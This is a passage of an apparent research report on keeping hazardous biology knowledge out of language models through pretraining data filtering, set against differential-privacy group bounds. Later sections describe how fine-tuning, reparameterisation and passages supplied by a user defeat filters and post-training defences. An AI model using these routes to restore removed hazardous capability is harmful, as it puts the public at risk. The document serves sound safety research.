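The training data was 409,935,485 web documents, plus 89,061,637 documents for a short final phase that included more scientific papers and question-and-answer text. The table shows results for the strictest filter, which skips the classifier and removes every document with two listed terms, and the loosest, which removes a document only if the classifier gives it a probability above one half. The table's document counts are calculated from the published percentages.

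| Filter | Removed from the web documents | Removed from the final phase | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list only | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) | 42.9 million |
| Keyword list and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) | 5.7 million |

The corpus builders had already deduplicated the web documents, so these counts cover only what remained. The documents average about 1,200 tokens, slightly longer than a VaultGemma sequence, so the number of records would be similar.

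The larger total includes many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filters removed news about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a discussion of software copy protection. On a labelled test set, only 44 per cent of the documents the keyword list flagged were proxy documents. That figure does not apply to the web, where proxy documents are much rarer and most other documents are not biology papers. The researchers did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult.

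Both totals count documents about a topic, most of which don't contain any given fact, so they are upper estimates for a single fact such as F, which might appear in 40 documents or 4,000. For a capability, the topic is the relevant unit, because a complex task requires many facts and the connections between them. A guarantee that a model can't help with such a task has to cover every document that teaches any part of it.

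### The epsilon that such a group requires

The table applies the group lemma to groups of different sizes. For each size, it shows the per-record epsilon needed for a group epsilon of 1, and the group epsilon that would result from a per-record epsilon of 2.0, the value for VaultGemma, the largest privately trained model found for this report. The last column gives the share of the group a developer would have to remove to leave ten records.

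| Records in the group | Per-record epsilon for a group epsilon of 1 | Group epsilon at 2.0 per record | Share to remove to leave ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 5.7 million | 0.00000018 | 11 million | 99.9998% |
| 10 million | 0.0000001 | 20 million | 99.9999% |
| 42.9 million | 0.000000023 | 86 million | 99.99998% |

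For 10 million records, the per-record epsilon would have to be 20 million times smaller than VaultGemma's. The per-record delta would also have to shrink, to at most about 6 × 10^(−14), to keep the group delta at one in a million. Tighter accounting would lower the group epsilons in the third column, but not by enough to make up this difference.

Noise that hid 34.5 million web documents about biology, 8.4 per cent of all the web documents, would also hide any other set of that size. The model could therefore learn very little about any subject that takes up less than a twelfth of the corpus, which is nearly every subject.

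A developer could instead try to shrink the group. Reducing 10,000 records to 10 means finding and removing 99.9 per cent of them. Even then, a group epsilon of 1 requires a per-record epsilon of 0.1, which is 20 times stricter than VaultGemma's.

Deduplication removes far less than 99.9 per cent of a group. In the 40-page example, it removes 11 pages, or about 28 per cent. It could reach 99.9 per cent only if nearly all the records were copies of a few texts, as with the wedding sentence in C4, but documents about a scientific subject are mostly different texts.

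### What filtering avoids

A developer who filters the corpus before training does not need the group bound. The model never trains on the removed documents, so it is already the reference model for a request to delete them, and its epsilon for those documents is zero whether there are 40 or 42.9 million of them.

The model can still learn the same facts from documents that the filter missed, just as it can from copies left in the retained data. The developer therefore has to make the list of documents to remove nearly complete, rather than make a per-record epsilon very small. The 99.9 per cent figure describes the same problem for deduplication.

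The keyword list found 98.2 per cent of the proxy documents in the labelled test set. At that rate, a filter would miss 179 of every 10,000 such documents. If the list found relevant documents in the corpus at the same rate, and all 5.7 million documents that the loosest filter removed were relevant, the list would have missed about another 100,000. The classifier can't recover them, because it processes only documents that the list has flagged, in order to return the harmless ones to the corpus.

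The 98.2 per cent figure is probably too high for web text. Most of the test documents were scientific papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, or rewritten versions of such papers. The only web documents in the test set were 1,027 that the keyword list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Without these documents, the figure was 98.0 per cent. The test therefore does not measure how often the list misses web pages that explain the subject in everyday language.

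Running several filters would help if they missed different documents. Two independent filters that each missed 1.8 per cent of hazardous documents would together miss only about 3 in 10,000. But a page with unusual vocabulary, or in another language, is likely to get past both. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text and applied it to an English web corpus, so their results do not show how well it would find translated pages.

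### Biology scores and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. When training on filtered data, they repeated some documents to reach the same total as the unfiltered model.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, and count the most probable answer as its choice.

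| Measure (per cent) | Unfiltered | Keyword list throughout | Keyword list, with the classifier in the final phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy questions, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy questions, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models performed at about the level of random guessing when the options were scored separately, but still scored 9 or 10 points above it when the options were shown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general strategies for multiple-choice questions. Such strategies may account for the difference, but some of the points could come from biology the models learned from documents left in the corpus.

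Filtering did not noticeably harm general ability. The filtered models' average scores were within two points of the unfiltered model's, and one was higher. Most of that gain came from a reading comprehension test, where the filtered model scored 54.1 per cent and the unfiltered one 47.1. Filtering out biology is unlikely to improve reading by seven points, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs, and a small loss would not show up in this comparison.

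The unfiltered model was also weak for its size. It scored 43 per cent on the proxy questions with the options shown, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model, scored 65. Filtering could lower a stronger model's score further, but a stronger model may also learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

The researchers did not include a model trained with the loosest filter in their main tests. The lower count of 5.7 million is the number of documents a classifier labeled relevant, and those tests don't show whether removing only these documents would be enough.

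### Text that the labels miss

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much a model learns from unwanted text that a filter misses. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Because they knew the language of every story, they could let a chosen share of the Spanish ones through the filter. Filtering worked well when it caught every Spanish story, but the model's ability to predict Spanish improved quickly once even a few got through.

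*Leakage* is the amount of unwanted text an ordinary model would have to train on to learn as much as the model under test learned from the missed text, divided by the amount missed. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains on a missed document just as it does on any other.

Their own method lowers leakage by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Labelled Spanish text updates only this part, and the developer sets its parameters to zero after training. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly change that part too, so the deletion also removes much of what the model learned from them. With 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, so leakage was below 1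 per cent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The researchers also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The labelling errors in this test were natural, because articles in other categories can contain biology. A filter that removed only biology articles left the model as good at predicting biology text as an unfiltered model trained with 5 per cent of the computation. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, lowered that figure to 4 per cent, and the new method lowered it to 1 per cent. The new method preserved more knowledge of the related sciences than the stricter filter did, but it reduced the efficiency of learning general knowledge by about 5 per cent.

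When many documents state the same fact, the few that a filter misses matter more than the share removed suggests. If the logarithmic rise that Gaber and colleagues measured held from one document to 10,000, the 179 documents missed by a filter that removes 98.2 per cent would give a model 56 per cent of the improvement that all 10,000 would. This calculation is rough, since real documents differ in how clearly they state a fact.

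Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove unwanted passages from otherwise harmless documents by deleting individual tokens, whereas a document filter must keep or delete each document whole. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. With either method, the largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their scores outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably.

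They also found that filtering is highly sensitive to labelling errors, but that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold and accepts losing more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues made the same choice when they deleted every document that contained two keywords.

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad samples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model grows. Both could be right. Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap between the two can widen as models grow even if the filtered model learns more from the documents the filter missed. None of these experiments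 used a model nearly as large as today's leading systems, so they don't show how much a very large model would learn from a few thousand missed documents.

### Teaching the subject again

A little further training often restores knowledge that a safeguard only hides. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models for this by fine-tuning them on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the full attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted it for more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' proxy knowledge, but it quickly undid the protections added after training.

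Other experiments found smaller advantages for filtering. The table shows how much more text on the unwanted subject a filtered model needed than a model treated with RMU to catch up with an unfiltered model. RMU is a common unlearning method that makes a trained model's internal processing of that subject close to random.

| Experiment | Filter | Text needed, relative to RMU |
| --- | --- | --- |
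| Rathi and Radford, medicine | documents | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | tokens, replaced by a blank marker | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | biology articles only | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | biology and related sciences | 7 times |

The table shows that the advantage of filtering depends heavily on how the developer filters, but it does not rank the filters, because the subjects, model sizes and measures differ. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the developer filters the corpus and also periodically trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

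Filtering can also give little lasting protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored almost all of the lost performance, although this took more computation for larger models.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think the harder part would be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. This argument is weaker for a hazardous fact that appears on many public web pages, because an attacker could gather the same pages that the developer removed.

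### Evidence without a bound

Test scores give a regulator information about a topic spread over millions of documents, where the group bound gives none. They also reflect everything the model learned in training, including from paraphrases, translations and documents the filter missed, which a deletion certificate does not. If the model can't answer questions about a subject, and further training does not quickly restore the knowledge, that is evidence that the remaining documents did not teach it much. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers which argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. A developer can produce this evidence without listing every relevant document or adding noise to training.

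A score, however, covers only the questions in the test. A model that knew the answers to 10 of the 1,076 questions in the version with separately scored options and guessed the rest would score 25.7 per cent on average, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The test could not distinguish it from a model that knew none of the answers. If one of those ten answers were F, a regulator could not tell from the total score. A group bound with a small epsilon would limit the probability of every answer, including answers to questions that are not in the test.

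O'Brien and colleagues also note that their experiments give only a lower bound on the worst case, since other methods might extract more from the same models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges their fine-tuning result, reporting that expressing the unfiltered model's parameters differently, which takes little compute, produces similar resistance. Slow relearning would then be weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, since a model that has the knowledge can also be slow to fine-tune. The paper also argues that leaving harmful data out of training does not limit what a model can work out from related material, or how easily someone can train it further.

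A model that lacks hazardous knowledge can still use information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a protection added after training that disrupts a model's processing of unwanted text, stopped them from using the passages. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages, none of the defences worked.
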